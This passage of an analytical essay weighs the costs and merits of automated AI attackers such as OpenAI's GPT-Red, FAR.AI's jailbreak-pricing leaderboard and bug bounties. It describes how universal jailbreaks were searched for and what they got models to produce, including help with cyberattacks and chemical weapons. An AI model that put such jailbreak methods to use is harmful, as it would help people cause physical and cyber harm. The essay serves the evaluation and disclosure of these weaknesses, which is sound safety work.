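OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-Red cost, and the announcement by Wallace and colleagues gives no dollar figure for training, queries or staff. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's 700,000-GPU-hour search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have cost $1.4 million, or 28 times the company's top biology reward. Small academic attackers cost far less. Gautam and colleagues ran one for $116, but that excludes the researchers' time, and their target lacked a commercial product's full defences.

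Most of the cost of a trained attacker comes before its first test, so the cost per finding depends on how often the developer uses it:

cost per finding = (set-up cost / number of tests + cost of each test) / findings per test

If an automated attacker costs $2 million to build and $30,000 per release to run and check, and a bounty that finds equally valuable flaws costs $150,000 per release, the attacker's total cost falls below the bounty's at the 17th release. A company that releases a model every month would reach that point in under a year and a half. One that releases two a year probably never would, because the attacker would be obsolete first. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks as training data, so it would be unfair to count GPT-Red's whole cost as the cost of finding flaws.

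The average cost per failure class also hides how expensive the latest findings were. In the previous section's invented contest, 40,000 attempts found 49 failure classes, but the last 10,000 found only two. At 15 cents per attempt, the average class cost $122, while those two cost $750 each. A developer deciding whether to continue should compare the $750, not the $122, with the price of bringing in different people or a different attacker.

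### FAR.AI's price for breaking a model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, rates models by how much it costs to break them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures this cost per universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

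Researchers assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that a program can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then on the full set of 72.

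| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per random one found | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
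| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The two cost columns measure different things. The $58 is the total spending on Grok 4.5, about $3,700, divided by 63. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching until the first confirmed success. In the cyber field, Grok's average is $24, but its first jailbreak would cost $206, partly because the attacker has to confirm that it works reliably.

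FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), blurs this distinction. It describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested, but the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. It also puts the cost of breaking Gemini at under $300, but the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is above $300 in every field.

The $14,200 is a lower bound calculated from the number of attacks tested. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks means that probably fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to test more than 300 on average to find one that works. The figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't be used to rank those cases. A longer search that also found nothing would raise it.

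A count of jailbreaks is more informative alongside the cost of finding them. Ten jailbreaks found in an afternoon suggest a weaker model than ten that took a year, and a price can be compared with what an attacker could afford. Timm and colleagues also adjust for near-duplicates. A model with ten working attacks based on different ideas is easier to break than one whose ten attacks are variations on a single idea, because a searcher is more likely to find one of ten separate weaknesses than one slightly larger one.

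The dollar figures depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. If the attacker skips the cheap first screening, the price of a first cyber jailbreak rises from $206 to $954 for Grok and from $581 to about $6,200 for Gemini. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the dollar figures because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

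The judge's errors probably make the models look safer than they are. Measured against human labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The misses matter much more than scattered false successes, because a jailbreak needs 54 successes out of 72 (75%) to count. In biology the judge missed 33% of successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and not count. They can't be quite that even, since ten biology jailbreaks reached 75% on the older Grok 4.3, but the biology results that show no jailbreaks are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

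The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, as the strongest automated attacks do. The high price therefore applies only to the kind of search tested. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and also worked on the leaderboard.

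### What a bounty provides besides findings

A bounty gives people a lawful way to report what they find. Trying to make a model produce harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed Grok's developer about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. People who find a jailbreak and have no way to report it may publish or sell it instead.

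Independence is the other usual argument for using outsiders, but bounties often limit it. The developer typically chooses the participants, grades their reports by a private standard and can forbid publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the developer also has a reason to play down severity, because a confirmed universal jailbreak embarrasses it. They want non-disclosure agreements to keep covering harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They also want an outside body to receive and grade reports. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as unpaid, already lets people take part without a non-disclosure agreement and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. FAR.AI's own test was more independent than most bounties,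 since FAR.AI chose the attacks and published the results, though it also does testing work for many developers.

Participants also show a developer what outsiders try when nobody gives them a list. This picture of real attackers is incomplete, since criminals don't apply to invitation-only programmes and some honest researchers refuse to sign the agreements. Timm and colleagues also note that someone refused by one model can turn to a weaker one, and a bounty on a single model can't reveal that.

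### Which jobs suit a machine

Machines are best at work that has to be repeated. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, using the same set of attacks. The ten expert-chosen jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 in biology failed on Grok 4.5, but about as many or more worked in each of the other fields. Repeating 1,500 attacks two weeks later would be slow and dull for a crowd, and the participants would presumably rather try something new.

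Automation also reduces how much harmful material people have to read. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, but five members of its team labelled only a sample of 600 responses to check the automated judge. Nearly 250 of those were real jailbreaks, so the team still read dangerous instructions, though a tiny fraction of what a fully manual test would have involved. A developer can't eliminate this exposure without giving up the human check on the judge.

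The expert-chosen attacks suggest one way to divide the work, with people choosing the techniques and a program assembling and testing the attacks. The program did the assembling and testing in both searches, but 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. However, the expert's attacks did best in the same fields as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues concluded that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but didn't uncover other weak points. The expert could choose only from the 67 listed techniques, so the test couldn't show whether people would have invented new ones.

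It therefore makes sense to run the cheap automated search first and pay people to find what it can't. If a script can jailbreak a model for $58, the developer has little reason to offer thousands of dollars per jailbreak before fixing the flaws the script can find. High rewards make more sense once such a search finds nothing. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000, the same month that FAR.AI's search found none in GPT-5.6 Sol.

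### Mixed arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI is using more automation and also paying outsiders more. In early November 2026 it raised the rewards in its security bounty, which covers ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI also pays loyalty bonuses and sets aside money for people who test new features. An automated attacker built around older features may be weakest there.

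OpenAI's engineers use its models to find flaws, reproduce them and test fixes in a system the company calls the Defense Factory. *Defense Factory* describes a recent security sprint that involved more than 250 people. If 250 people each worked just one 40-hour week, the total would be 10,000 hours, nearly three times what the whole crowd worked on Anthropic's demo. OpenAI adds that marking a finding as resolved in its records doesn't prove that a working fix is in place.

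On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another sprint, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models. Four days later it announced that another firm, Hacktron, would examine its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). In the Cathedral sprint, outsiders bring their own ideas about where to look, and the models do some of the searching. These projects protect OpenAI's computer systems and don't test whether its models resist jailbreaks. However, Wallace and colleagues also plan to keep human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red for prompt injection.

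### The danger of owning a strong attacker

A criminal could use a program built to find flaws for a developer. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red could break nearly every model they tried, including OpenAI's products up to GPT-5.5. Anyone who stole it could attack any of those models still in service and companies that had built agents on them. The vending-machine test showed that its attacks work outside the laboratory. OpenAI told the machine's operators about the weaknesses, and the operators were testing new safeguards when OpenAI published the result.

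OpenAI therefore keeps GPT-Red, which it deliberately trained in malicious skills, internal and separate from the models it releases. As a result, outsiders can't check the claims about GPT-Red, and other developers can't use it to test their own models.

Even if the model stays private, the attacks it has found are dangerous, and a file of them is easier to copy and use than the model. Human findings need similar care. FAR.AI removed the operational details from its public report and offers the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers on request. In a large bounty programme, hundreds of people know about attacks, and any of them might leak a few. An automated attacker collects far more attacks in one place, so a single theft or dishonest employee could release them all.
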